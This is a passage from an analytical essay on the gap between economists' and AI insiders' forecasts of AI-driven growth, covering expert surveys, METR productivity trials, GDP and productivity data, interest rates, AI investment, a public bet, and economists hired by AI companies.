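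The published figures imply that Δ is about one percentage point for 2025–2029. The formula squares Δ, so the result would change quickly if economists expected more from AI. If Δ were about seven points and everything else stayed the same, disagreement about AI would matter as much as disagreement about economics. In practice, though, people who expect large effects would probably also disagree more about their size.

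The paper's appendix illustrates the reversal with an invented example. One forecaster gives rapid progress a 40 percent chance and expects growth of 8 percent with it and 2 percent without it. The other gives it a 10 percent chance and expects growth of 6 percent with it and 2.4 percent without it. Disagreement about the odds accounts for 11 percent of the variance, compared with 3.1 percent for disagreement about growth within a scenario.

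The people surveyed made the economic judgment that AI capability has a small effect on growth, so their views of AI barely affect their forecasts. Views of AI could still matter to the forecasts of people who think rapid progress would add 10 or 20 points to growth.

The timing also weakens the result for 2025–2029, because the scenarios describe AI in 2030 and most of the growth in that period would happen before AI reached that level. Someone who expected explosive growth to begin in 2031 could still forecast ordinary growth for 2025–2029. The results for 2045–2049 are better evidence because they avoid this problem, and they show the same pattern.

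The method also can't separate slow from moderate progress. Respondents gave a full range of growth rates only for rapid progress and for their overall forecast, so Karger and colleagues had to infer one range for the other two scenarios together. Economists disagreed most about how likely slow progress is. The middle half of them gave it a probability between 17 and 60 percent, compared with 7 to 20 percent for rapid progress. If expecting slow rather than moderate progress affects their growth forecasts, the calculation counts that effect as disagreement about economics. This probably doesn't change the conclusion, because economists' median growth forecasts for the two scenarios in 2025–2029 differ by only 0.6 percentage points.

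The top scenario is also very broad. It covers AI that barely meets the description as well as AI far beyond it, and it combines software with robots. Two people who both assume rapid progress may have different machines in mind, and the method would again count the resulting difference in their growth forecasts as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think the effect is limited. In their written explanations, most respondents who departed from the scenario did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

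### Who answered

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 of them (about 3 percent) completed the survey. They kept the 121 who met their criteria. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group of well-known economists they had hoped to include, and the economists who took part were younger and more European than those invited. Weighting the answers to correct for experience and region made little difference. But weighting can't correct for any effect that views about AI had on who was willing to spend a day on the questions.

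The AI company sample is even thinner. The researchers listed about 2,200 people at AI companies, including some duplicates, and got usable responses from 27. Nearly half of the "AI experts" work on policy. Comparing 69 economists with this group provides little evidence about the founders and essayists who make the best-known growth claims.

Medians also don't show the respondents who come closest to those claims. For the late 2040s under rapid progress, a quarter of the AI experts expected growth of 10 percent or more, while another quarter expected 3.1 percent or less. That spread is much wider than the gap between the typical AI expert and the typical economist. Before pooling the forecasts to calculate variance, Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10 percent so that a few extreme answers would not dominate. The cap doesn't affect the medians in the table, but it counts a forecast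 of 30 percent as 10 percent, which reduces both the measured disagreement about economics and the measured effect of rapid progress.

The LEAP panel, which included 54 economists, 126 AI experts and 51 computer scientists, provides a check on the small samples. Assuming rapid progress, their median growth forecasts for the late 2040s were 4, 6 and 5.5 percent, respectively. The gap between economists and AI experts is about the same as in the main survey, and again no group's median is close to 30 percent.

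### The scenarios and AI in late 2026

Some of the slow scenario already looks out of date. In that scenario, AI in 2030 does half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day, but METR's time horizon for public models has reached 27 hours, more than three working days. METR's tasks are tidier than freelance jobs, and the scenario requires AI to match people on cost and reliability, but AI has four more years to close the remaining gap.

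Other parts of the scenarios are harder to judge. The moderate scenario includes driverless taxis that can go anywhere, while today's services cover only particular cities. Someone who gives more weight to robots than to software could reasonably expect 2030 to look most like the slow scenario. But for cognitive work, a 39 percent chance of slow progress now seems much too high.

The experts on the panel have also been slow to catch up with AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May that asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year. The record at the time was an hour and a half, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model. The share of experts who thought AI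 most likely to be a "technology of the century", on a par with electricity, had risen from 38 percent the previous summer to 53 percent.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), who writes about AI forecasting, compares a wider set of predictions with 18 months of progress. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. He estimates that what the leaders predicted for the next six months took between six and eighteen months. On capability, then, insiders have recently been more accurate than outsiders, including people with excellent records in forecasting other subjects.

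Correcting the economists' odds would still change their growth forecasts very little. If they shifted all their probability from slow to moderate progress, expected growth for 2025–2029 would rise by about 0.2 percentage points. If they became certain of rapid progress, it would rise by less than one percentage point. Better information about AI would raise their forecasts much more only if it also changed their minds about what capable AI does to an economy.

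### Different people, different disagreements

Cunningham's findings and those of Karger and colleagues can both be right because they cover different people. Cunningham compared published forecasts that make very different assumptions about AI. When those assumptions are as far apart as Acemoglu's 4.6 percent of tasks and Korinek and Suh's full automation, they are bound to explain much of the difference in predicted growth. Karger and colleagues surveyed two professions whose members, on average, gave nearly the same odds for AI progress, so those odds could hardly explain a difference between the groups.

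But it's hard to tell from published forecasts which cause matters more. Authors who assume full automation often also choose models in which nothing else holds growth back, so their views about AI and economics are correlated. Cunningham's conclusion is based on his reading of these forecasts. The survey has the advantage of holding the description of AI fixed, but most of its respondents don't hold the extreme views.

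The survey also shows roughly how much closer economists would be to the insiders on growth if they agreed about AI. Amodei's lower figure is 10 percent a year, 7.5 points above the median economist's forecast. Under the assumption of rapid AI progress, the median forecast rises by one point, which closes about an eighth of that gap. So at least for the typical economist surveyed, most of the gap comes from something other than disagreement about whether AI will reach the rapid scenario.

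The disagreement could still be about AI if insiders are imagining systems more powerful than those in the rapid scenario. Amodei imagines "a country of geniuses" in a data centre, and many millions of such systems might well do more than that scenario describes. Karger and colleagues accept that their scenarios may not capture the most extreme beliefs. A survey could test this by adding a fourth scenario, in which AI and robots can do every job more cheaply than people, and asking both groups to forecast growth with no upper limit on their answers.

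### Views that did not converge

The Forecasting Research Institute had found a similar pattern in a tournament it ran in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Superforecasters and experts on global risks spent several months making forecasts and trying to persuade each other. The median superforecaster gave about a 3 percent chance that world growth would exceed 15 percent in any year before 2100. Yet superforecasters gave about a 75 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2100 that AGI existed. Most of them evidently expected AGI without explosive growth, so their doubts about growth can't have come mainly from doubts about whether AGI was possible.

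The months of debate brought the groups little closer on AI risk, so the institute tried again in 2023 with 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. They spent eight weeks reading and discussing each other's arguments. At the start, the median worried participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25 percent, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1 percent. By the end, the figures were 20 percent and 0.12 percent. The sample was very small, and a debate about catastrophe is only indirect evidence about growth. But if the two sides had disagreed mainly because each lacked facts the other had, eight weeks should have narrowed the gap more.

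Questions about AI forecasts are also easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* drew criticism because a question about the three scenarios asked people to predict how the panel would later judge AI progress, rather than to say what they themselves expected to happen. The institute revised its report. The March survey also asked which scenario a panel of experts would choose as the closest match, so its odds partly reflect what respondents think other experts will say.

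In October 2026, EconoTimes reported a newer finding from the institute that roughly four in five people in each group surveyed thought life in late 2030 would seem broadly similar to life today. The question was about how the world would look, not GDP. Over four years, annual growth of 2 percent makes an economy 8 percent larger, and annual growth of 5 percent makes it 22 percent larger. Either could feel familiar. Annual growth of 30 percent would nearly triple the economy, so most respondents probably don't expect explosive growth by 2030, but we can't tell from their answers whether they expect ordinary growth or growth that AI has sped up a good deal.

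## What data, markets and bets show so far

The US economy has grown at close to its usual pace since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. GDP rose by just under 3 percent in both 2023 and 2024, and by 2.2 percent over the four quarters of 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 it grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). One quarter is a poor guide, though, because quarterly rates have ranged from 0.1 to 4.3 percent since the start of 2025, according to Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026).

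### Productivity since 2023

| Period | Labour productivity growth | TFP growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 2024 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2025 | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% | not yet published |

These are official figures for US businesses outside farming. The labour productivity figures are in CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) and the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The total factor productivity figures are in FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*.

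Labour productivity has grown by 2.1 percent a year since late 2019, up from 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle. But 2.1 percent is also the average since 1947, and the current cycle began three years before ChatGPT was released. Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* gives a higher rate of 2.7 percent a year from the start of 2023 to the third quarter of 2025. That rate is higher partly because the period starts just after a bad year, 2022, when total factor productivity fell by 1.1 percent.

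Growth in total factor productivity has halved while AI has spread. In 2025 output grew by 2.6 percent, and the combined inputs of labour and capital grew by 1.7 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). So most of that year's growth came from more equipment and labour. This would be consistent with companies buying a lot of computers and not yet getting much out of them, but the figures would look much the same if AI had no effect on productivity.

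### Building AI and using it

AI can currently raise GDP in two ways. Companies spend money on data centres, chips and software, which counts as investment, and other companies may produce more because they use AI. The growth forecasts are mostly about the second.

Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in the initial estimate for the third quarter of 2026. AI spending accounted for about a fifth of the economy's 2.2 percent growth over the four quarters of 2025, or a little over 0.4 percentage points. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) gives a much higher figure of 1.39 points for the year to September 2026, but it takes that figure from another news outlet, and it isn't clear whether the figure allows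 for imports.

The economist James Hamilton, in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), describes AI's net contribution to GDP as more modest than the investment figures suggest, because of imports. If a US company buys $1 billion of chips from Taiwan, investment rises by $1 billion, but statisticians subtract the same amount as imports, so GDP doesn't change.

Spending on data centres also has to keep rising to keep adding to growth. If it rises from 2 to 3 percent of GDP in a year, it adds about one percentage point to growth that year, before subtracting imports. If it then stays at 3 percent, it adds almost nothing further.

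The contribution from using AI is much harder to measure, and official statistics don't separate it from other influences on productivity. Economists working with the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated in November 2025 that generative AI had raised US labour productivity by up to 1.3 percent since ChatGPT's release, or a little under half a percentage point a year. If this is right, AI has already added more than Acemoglu expects from it in ten years. But the estimate relies on workers' own reports of how much time AI saved them, and there is good reason to distrust such reports.

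### The METR trial

The best reason is METR's 2025 trial, in which 16 experienced programmers worked on large open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each. METR randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available at the time.

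METR also asked economists and machine-learning researchers to forecast the result.

| Who | Expected or reported change in time per task with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists, forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning researchers, forecast | 38% less |
| The programmers, before the trial | 24% less |
| The programmers, after the trial | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The result is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent more time, but even the lower bound is far from the forecasts. Both groups of experts wrongly predicted that AI would save time, and their errors were almost the same size. Knowledge of growth theory or machine learning helped little, because the result depended on how these programmers worked. They already knew their code extremely well, their projects had high and often unwritten standards, and they accepted less than half of the code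 that the AI suggested. The programmers knew all this, yet they expected AI to save them time and still believed it had after they finished.

This is a single trial of 16 people doing work where AI had unusually little to add, so it provides little evidence about the average office worker.

METR started a larger version in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. The programmers who came back from the first trial now took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI, and these were likely to be the tasks where AI helped most. METR decided to change the design as a result.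 AI was probably speeding these programmers up by early 2026, but nobody has a good measurement of how much.

### What GDP leaves out

Some of AI's benefits won't appear in economic statistics even if people measure everything correctly. If someone asks a free chatbot to explain a tax form instead of paying an accountant $200, they are better off, but GDP falls by $200 unless they spend the money on something else. If an employee uses AI to finish a report by three o'clock and then relaxes until five, neither output nor recorded hours change.

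The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much money they would accept to give up generative AI for a month. From the answers, they estimated that users gained about $97 billion in benefits in 2024. That is equivalent to about 0.3 percent of GDP, though most of it is not counted in GDP. It is larger than the yearly gain in most of the low forecasts. It makes little difference to the high forecasts, because the uncounted benefits would have to be roughly a hundred times as large to raise growth from ordinary rates to 30 percent.

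### Why a few years of data cannot decide

If the low forecasts are right, AI's effect on growth should be almost invisible so far. Arnon forecasts that AI would add 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025, and Acemoglu's forecast averages 0.07 points a year. When the government revised its growth estimate for the third quarter of 2026 from 3.4 to 4.3 percent, it raised the estimated level of GDP by about 0.2 percent, as much as Acemoglu expects AI to add to productivity in three years.

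The smaller AI's effect on growth, the longer it would take to detect. For a rough calculation, suppose growth varies by about one percentage point from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI, and economists somehow know what average growth would have been without AI. To be reasonably confident of an effect, they need it to be about twice the standard error of the average, which shrinks with the square root of the number of years. An extra 3 points of annual growth would be detectable in one year. An extra 0.7 points, Aghion and Bunel's estimate, would take about eight years, and an extra 0.1 points would take about 400.

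The data so far can only test high forecasts, and most of those put the gains later. If AI added 0.1 percentage points to annual growth in 2025 and its contribution doubled every year, it would add only 0.4 points in 2027, which is hard to tell apart from Aghion and Bunel's forecast. It would add 3.2 points in 2030 and 12.8 in 2032. Current growth rates are roughly consistent with both the early years of such a path and AI never mattering much.

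The data count against explosive growth that starts very soon. GATE's default settings give growth of 23 percent in 2027, so growth would have to rise from its present rate to about five times that of the best recent quarter within about a year. The Anthropic scenario that Clark cited will also face its first real test soon, because it requires growth to average more than 9 percent a year from 2027.

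### Real interest rates

Financial markets could in principle provide earlier evidence, because investors must act now on what they expect to happen. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that if investors expected AI to transform the economy soon, real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would be high.

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow. Lenders become scarce and borrowers plentiful, so the interest rate rises. The same happens if people expect AI to kill everyone, since there is no point in saving for a future they won't see. A standard formula combines the two:

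$$r = \rho + \gamma g + p$$

Here *r* is the real interest rate, ρ is how impatient people are, *g* is expected growth in consumption, and *p* is the yearly chance of extinction. The number γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. Economists often set it at one or more. If γ is one and investors became certain that growth would be 10 percent instead of 2 percent, they would push real rates up by 8 percentage points.

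Models of explosive growth imply even higher returns. In Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, investors earn 40 percent a year after depreciation.

Actual rates are far below this. Ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid about 1.4 percent in January 2023, when the essay came out, and about 1.9 percent at the end of 2025. If investors are well informed, they do not confidently expect explosive growth in the next decade.

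They might still think it possible, and the argument is much weaker against moderate odds. Suppose the economy will grow by either 2 or 30 percent a year over the next ten years, with γ at one. A 50 percent chance of the fast path would raise the ten-year rate by about 6 points, but a 20 percent chance would raise it by only 2 points, and a 5 percent chance by half a point. The effect is small because bond buyers care mostly about the future in which they stay relatively poor and need the money. Real rates also depend on government borrowing and the Federal Reserve, so nobody can attribute the half-point rise since 2023 to AI.

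Bond investors may also not have considered how AI could affect growth. Chow and colleagues rely on markets being good at combining what people know, but few bond traders know enough about both AI and economic growth to forecast its effect. Still, anyone confident that the market is wrong can try to profit by borrowing at today's long-term rates, which gives informed people a reason to correct it.

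### What AI investment implies

Investment by technology companies points to a much larger effect than bond yields do. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026), Wachter and Wachter, a finance professor and a hedge fund employee, ask how productive AI would have to become for this investment to make sense.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
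| Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, in billions | $155 | $226 | $381 | $755 | $1,090 |
| As a share of US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

The shares are approximate because the companies also build abroad. For comparison, telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5 percent of GDP in the late 1990s.

Wachter and Wachter assume that companies invest until the last dollar breaks even. In their model, the amount of capital a company wants is proportional to its productivity, so a jump in investment shows the jump in productivity it expects. To justify the 2027 figure, productivity in the AI sector would have to rise about 2.7-fold. That alone would add 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030, or a bit over one point a year.

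They then allow for further jumps of the same size, with a 50 percent chance of one in each of two years. This produces scenarios with much higher growth, the highest of which they call the "singularity". The paper's abstract puts the extra growth in that scenario at 58 points by 2030 and its introduction at about 40, which is 9 to 12 points a year.

Only the 5 points come from the investment data. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50 percent odds because they represent maximum uncertainty and produce a range similar to the industry's forecasts. The high scenarios therefore aren't independent evidence for those forecasts.

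Even 5 points is hard to reconcile with Acemoglu's estimate. His gain of 0.66 percent would be worth about $210 billion a year to the United States after a decade, while these five companies expect to spend $755 billion in 2026 alone. Foreign customers will pay for some of that spending, but the companies either expect far more from AI than he does or are spending far too much.

The companies investing in AI could be making a mistake. Telecom companies in the late 1990s also invested as if demand would soar, and many went bankrupt. A company may also invest mainly because it fears losing customers to a rival that does, so total investment could exceed what any of the companies would think sensible for the industry. The 2027 figures are Wachter and Wachter's own estimates, since no company has given official guidance for that year. Investment data show what executives in the AI industry believe,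 and those executives were already on the optimistic side of the dispute.

The paper also offers a reason why bond yields have stayed low. In its model, long-run growth averages about 7 percent a year, but the rate on safe bonds rises by only about half a percentage point, because greater uncertainty about the future makes investors want safe assets more. The extra return they demand for holding shares rather than safe bonds rises by about 3 percentage points. If this is right, investors could expect quite fast growth even when real rates are low, so low rates are much weaker evidence that they don't expect it.

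### A bet on 15 percent

In August 2026 Ben Moll and Andrew Ho bet against explosive AI-driven growth. The philosopher William MacAskill, the machine-learning researcher Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen took the other side. According to the published terms, *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above its highest level in any quarter at least a year earlier. Because the comparison is with the earlier peak, a rebound from a recession does not count. The bettors also agreed that "per person" counts only humans, in case official statistics ever include AI systems in the population.

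| Pair | Fast growth | No fast growth |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moll | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Albanie and Ho | $25,000 | $100,000 |
| Cohen and Ho | $25,000 | $100,000 |
| Total | $60,000 | $240,000 |

All amounts rise with inflation, and nobody has to deposit money upfront. EconoTimes, citing the economist Arnold Kling, gave different details in November. In that account, Moll would lose $80,000 or win $20,000, Dwarkesh Patel has joined MacAskill's side, and Robin Hanson supports the other side. Others may have joined after August, but the published terms don't list them.

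The odds imply a 20 percent chance of fast growth, but that isn't necessarily anyone's estimate. Someone who thinks the chance is 25 percent and someone who thinks it is 5 percent would both expect to gain from the bet. It does suggest that the side betting on fast growth puts the chance at roughly 20 percent or higher, and the other side at roughly 20 percent or lower. If anything, the minimum for the first side should be a little above 20 percent, since money is worth less to people when everyone has become much richer.

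The bet's threshold is so high that Moll and Ho would still win if growth were 10 percent a year from 2028 to 2033. Growth that fast would bear out Amodei's lower figure and show that nearly every economist's forecast was far too low. Even Anthropic's extreme scenario, with GDP growth of 15.4 percent around 2030, might not reach the threshold after subtracting population growth. Moll and Imas cite the bet as evidence that they mean what they say about double-digit growth, but a bet at 10 percent would have been a better test of that.

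In an older bet, described in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, Matthew Barnett wins against Ted Sanders if, in any year by 2043, gross world product or world energy consumption exceeds its previous peak by more than 30 percent. The energy measure is useful because it doesn't depend on how statisticians value new products, though a more efficient economy could grow fast without using much more energy.

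### Tests that could come sooner

Anton Shenk, writing in AI Frontiers, suggests several things to watch well before 2033:

- **Wages by occupation.** If copywriters' wages fall while nurses, teachers and tradespeople keep their value, AI is mastering only the easy tasks, as Acemoglu expects. If wage gaps narrow across many occupations, faster than retraining could explain, AI is moving on to the hard ones.
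- **Use in regulated industries.** If adoption keeps accelerating in health care and similar sectors, institutions are less of an obstacle than the OECD's economists think. If it levels off there, they are a serious one.
- **Research.** If patents per dollar of research spending rise, clinical trials succeed more often, and scientific output starts to grow with computing power instead of the number of scientists, the idea feedback has begun.

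In May 2026 Shenk thought the evidence so far favoured the sceptics. Fewer than 10 percent of firms in most sectors had adopted AI, wage gaps weren't narrowing, and he saw no upturn in scientific productivity.

The adoption test is probably the best of these, because the two sides make clearly different predictions and the Census Bureau already collects the data. The wage test is harder to interpret. Nurses' wages could hold up because AI can't help with nursing, or because AI has made everything else so cheap that nursing has become the bottleneck. Jones's weak links argument implies the second even if AI is extremely capable. Patents are hard to interpret too, because AI makes it easier to write an application whether or not the invention is any good. Clinical trials are a better measure because a drug still has to work in patients, but they take years.

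Labour's share of income, another possible indicator of AI's effects, fell to 52.9 percent of business output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics' series began in 1947. Models in which machines replace workers predict a fall, and Anthropic's extreme scenario includes a large one. But the share had been falling for about two decades before ChatGPT, so only a much faster fall than before would be evidence of AI's effects.

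## Whether missing knowledge explains the gap

If economists and AI researchers disagree mainly because each group lacks the other's knowledge, people who know both fields should agree with each other more than the two groups do. So far, they have agreed much more on how to model AI's effect on growth than on how large the effect will be.

The clearest example is the Anthropic paper behind Jack Clark's $44 trillion figure. Two of its authors had published very different results. Anton Korinek had described a scenario with growth of 18 percent a year, and Charles Jones had simulated a future in which growth rises to only 2.5 percent by 2075. They now share a model, but they use it to present three scenarios without saying which is most likely.

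### From automated office work to GDP

Korinek and colleagues divide jobs into cognitive ones, such as management, sales and office work, and all others. Cognitive jobs employ 62 percent of US workers, and AI affects only those. The productivity gain is roughly a product of four numbers:

$$\text{TFP gain} \approx s_L \times m \times d \times a$$

Here *m* is the share of today's work that AI can affect, *d* is the share of that work people use AI for, *a* is the gain on each task in logarithms, and *s<sub>L</sub>* is labour's share of income (60 percent). This is Acemoglu's formula, and the modest scenario's inputs for 2030 (*m* = 20 percent, *d* = 20 percent and *a* = 0.30) are close to his.

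In the extreme scenario, the product is 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.80, or about 14 percent. GDP rises by much more than that because a company that automates a task needs computers instead of a worker. Investment grows until the economy has 56 percent more capital than it would have without AI, which adds more to GDP than the productivity gain does. Unemployment among displaced office workers offsets some of the increase, leaving GDP 32 percent higher.

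| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP growth over the year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The growth rates in the last row are not steady. In the extreme scenario, AI already does about half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Once AI does all of today's cognitive work, growth can stay fast only if machines keep improving or robots take over physical work, and the model does not include robots.

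Korinek and colleagues say the three scenarios are not predictions and nobody can rule out any of them today. Anthropic adds that the extreme scenario would probably require AI systems that improve themselves. The scenarios hardly differ before 2028, though Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that the next year or two could show which one the economy is following.

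### Is the range about AI or economics?

One economic model can produce growth of either 2.4 or 15.4 percent, but only some of the assumptions that change between the scenarios are about what AI can do. The difference in growth therefore doesn't show that the dispute is only about AI.

The next table starts with the extreme scenario and replaces one assumption at a time with its modest value. The figures are rough calculations using the paper's equations for an economy in which displaced workers find new jobs immediately, so the first row shows 43 percent instead of 32.

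| Assumption lowered to its modest value | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| None | +43% |
| Productivity gain per task | +31% |
| Replacing workers, and new tasks for people | +24% |
| Share of work AI can affect | +14% |
| Share of that work done with AI | +12% |

Adoption makes the largest difference, slightly more than how much work AI can affect. If people used very capable AI for only a fifth of what it can do, GDP would rise by about 12 percent, which is closer to the substantial scenario than to the extreme one. Economists know more than AI researchers about adoption, although it also depends on how reliable AI becomes. So the paper shows that high growth by 2030 requires optimistic answers to questions from both fields, not that the dispute is only about AI.

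A purely economic assumption also matters a good deal. If the supply of capital responded a third as strongly to higher returns, GDP in the extreme scenario would be 21 percent rather than 32 percent higher than without AI.

The model also holds fixed most of the factors that separate ordinary from explosive growth. All three scenarios have the same bottlenecks and very little idea feedback, and none includes robots. Someone who expects growth of 30 percent a year therefore has to assume both better AI and a different economic model, such as Epoch AI's GATE.

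The paper also gives weak evidence that missing economic knowledge can lower growth forecasts. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 US adults what AI will be able to do, how much people will use it and how much time it will save, then ran the answers through the model. The median result was growth of 5.3 percent in the year to 2030, which works out at roughly 3.6 percent a year over 2025–2029. In the survey that compared economists with AI experts, members of the public forecast growth directly, and their median for those years was 2.4 percent.

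The two samples are different and the model may be wrong. But people may also not work out what their own beliefs about AI imply for growth. If so, not knowing economics makes their forecasts too low. The trespassing explanation, however, works only if this lack of knowledge makes AI researchers' forecasts too high.

### Do people who know both fields agree?

Before publishing, Anthropic asked outside economists to comment on a draft. They included Acemoglu, Ben Moll, Tom Cunningham and Jones's co-author Christopher Tonetti. According to Anthropic, some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what is already visible in the data. More than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. The reviewers had similar training and saw the same equations, but they disagreed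 about which futures were plausible. Acemoglu and Gans, both economists, disagree about AI itself.

People who study AI progress for a living also disagree. Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines* is a conversation between two of the institute's researchers, whose estimates of the time until milestones such as sustained growth above 5 percent differ by a factor of two or three. They work on the same team, so they have access to the same information. Clancy and Besiroglu were also still far from agreeing when their debate ended.

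Some evidence points the other way. Several people who know both subjects well avoid the most extreme growth forecasts for the next decade. Moll and Alex Imas suggest a baseline of 4 to 5 percent, well above most economists' forecasts, and Ege Erdil does not expect the 30 percent growth that his own model can produce. Clark, who has spent years at an AI company and now leads its economic research, told NPR that AI will get "really, really good" but will enter the economy more slowly.

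People who know both fields may hold moderate views because learning the other field corrected errors on both sides. But people with moderate views may also be the ones most willing to learn a second field. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had studied growth theory and worked at OpenAI, still wrote of economic growth of 30 percent a year and beyond.

### Economists who join AI companies

Economists who move to AI companies provide another test. They gain technical knowledge, so if a lack of it was keeping their forecasts low, the forecasts should rise.

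Between May and July 2026, Anthropic hired Jones and Korinek, and Google hired Imas, who is now director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind. All three are on leave from their universities, as Tiku reports in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (2026).

Jones is the most useful case because he had finished a long article on AI and growth before Anthropic approached him. He became a paid employee there on 30 June. *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones 2026), a Chinese translation of the article, considers the next 25 to 30 years. Jones finds both a large acceleration and business as usual plausible, and expects something in between. He thinks growth might exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually removes nearly all the bottlenecks.

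He was also following the technology closely. The article discusses METR's time horizons and the growth of computing power, and says that in ten years AI may be able to do almost anything a very capable person can do on a computer. So his caution about growth did not come from low expectations of AI's capabilities.

His first paper at Anthropic similarly presents ordinary and extreme futures without choosing between them. It also uses the same elasticity of substitution, one half, as the main example in his article. Nothing in it suggests that joining the company raised his forecast, but he had been there for less than three months, and a paper without probabilities could hardly show a change of mind.

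Imas has been more definite. In September, while he was working for Google DeepMind, he and Moll called double-digit growth extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. That view is not convenient for an AI company, unlike his statement, reported in Westfield's *Google DeepMind Economist Warns of an AI ‘Cascade Effect’ on Jobs* (2026), that he has seen no evidence of AI causing job losses.

#### What they gain from access

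Economists who work inside an AI company can use data that outsiders don't have. Korinek and coauthors used records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude to estimate that AI already affects 14 percent of work. Their colleagues had estimated from conversations with Claude that it makes people about five times as productive on the tasks they bring to it, but the paper starts from much smaller gains of 35 to 57 percent, which match field trials and the experience of leading firms.

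For 2030, though, they took the share of work AI can affect from the range in Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, which describe 2023 language models. They have so far learned more from access to a leading AI company about how people use AI today than about what AI will be able to do.

Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research for a time, told Tiku that usage data won't show whether an AI agent is about to replace a worker. To see that, she said, one has to watch a company redesign its whole workflow. Economists outside AI companies can observe this just as well.

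#### What it may cost them

The new jobs come with better pay and possibly shares in a company worth around a trillion dollars. The employer may also control what new hires publish. Brad Carson, who chairs a political committee that Anthropic helps fund, told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers their new employers wouldn't let them publish. He did not name the companies.

Cunningham, who compiled the table of forecasts, left OpenAI's economics team in September 2025 and now works at METR. In his farewell message he described a tension between doing research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* says OpenAI had reportedly become more guarded about publishing negative findings, such as how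 many jobs AI might replace.

Anthropic's economists describe their employer differently. Peter McCrory, one of Korinek's co-authors, told interviewers that he joined partly because the company was willing to publish research, as The Transcript Desk reports in *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*. An employee's statement is weak evidence, but Anthropic did publish a scenario in which 18 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed.

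Most of these accusations concern jobs, not growth. An AI company might want the public to hear about high growth but not about lost jobs. In Korinek and colleagues' model, though, the same automation produces both, so it would be hard to publish one result without the other. Selective publication is probably the larger risk for growth research. If a company's economists concluded that the modest scenario was by far the most likely, investors would want to know, but outsiders can't tell whether the company would let the economists say so.

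The conflict can also extend to public policy. Jones co-leads a Federal Reserve task force on productivity and jobs, according to SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*. Anthropic says he serves as an independent expert.

These moves are also a poor test of whether knowledge leads to agreement, because companies choose whom to hire. Jones, Korinek and Imas had all written about the possible benefits of very advanced AI before they were hired. If the economists at AI companies come to agree with their colleagues, this may be partly because they were already unusually open to the idea.

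### Weak arguments and starting beliefs

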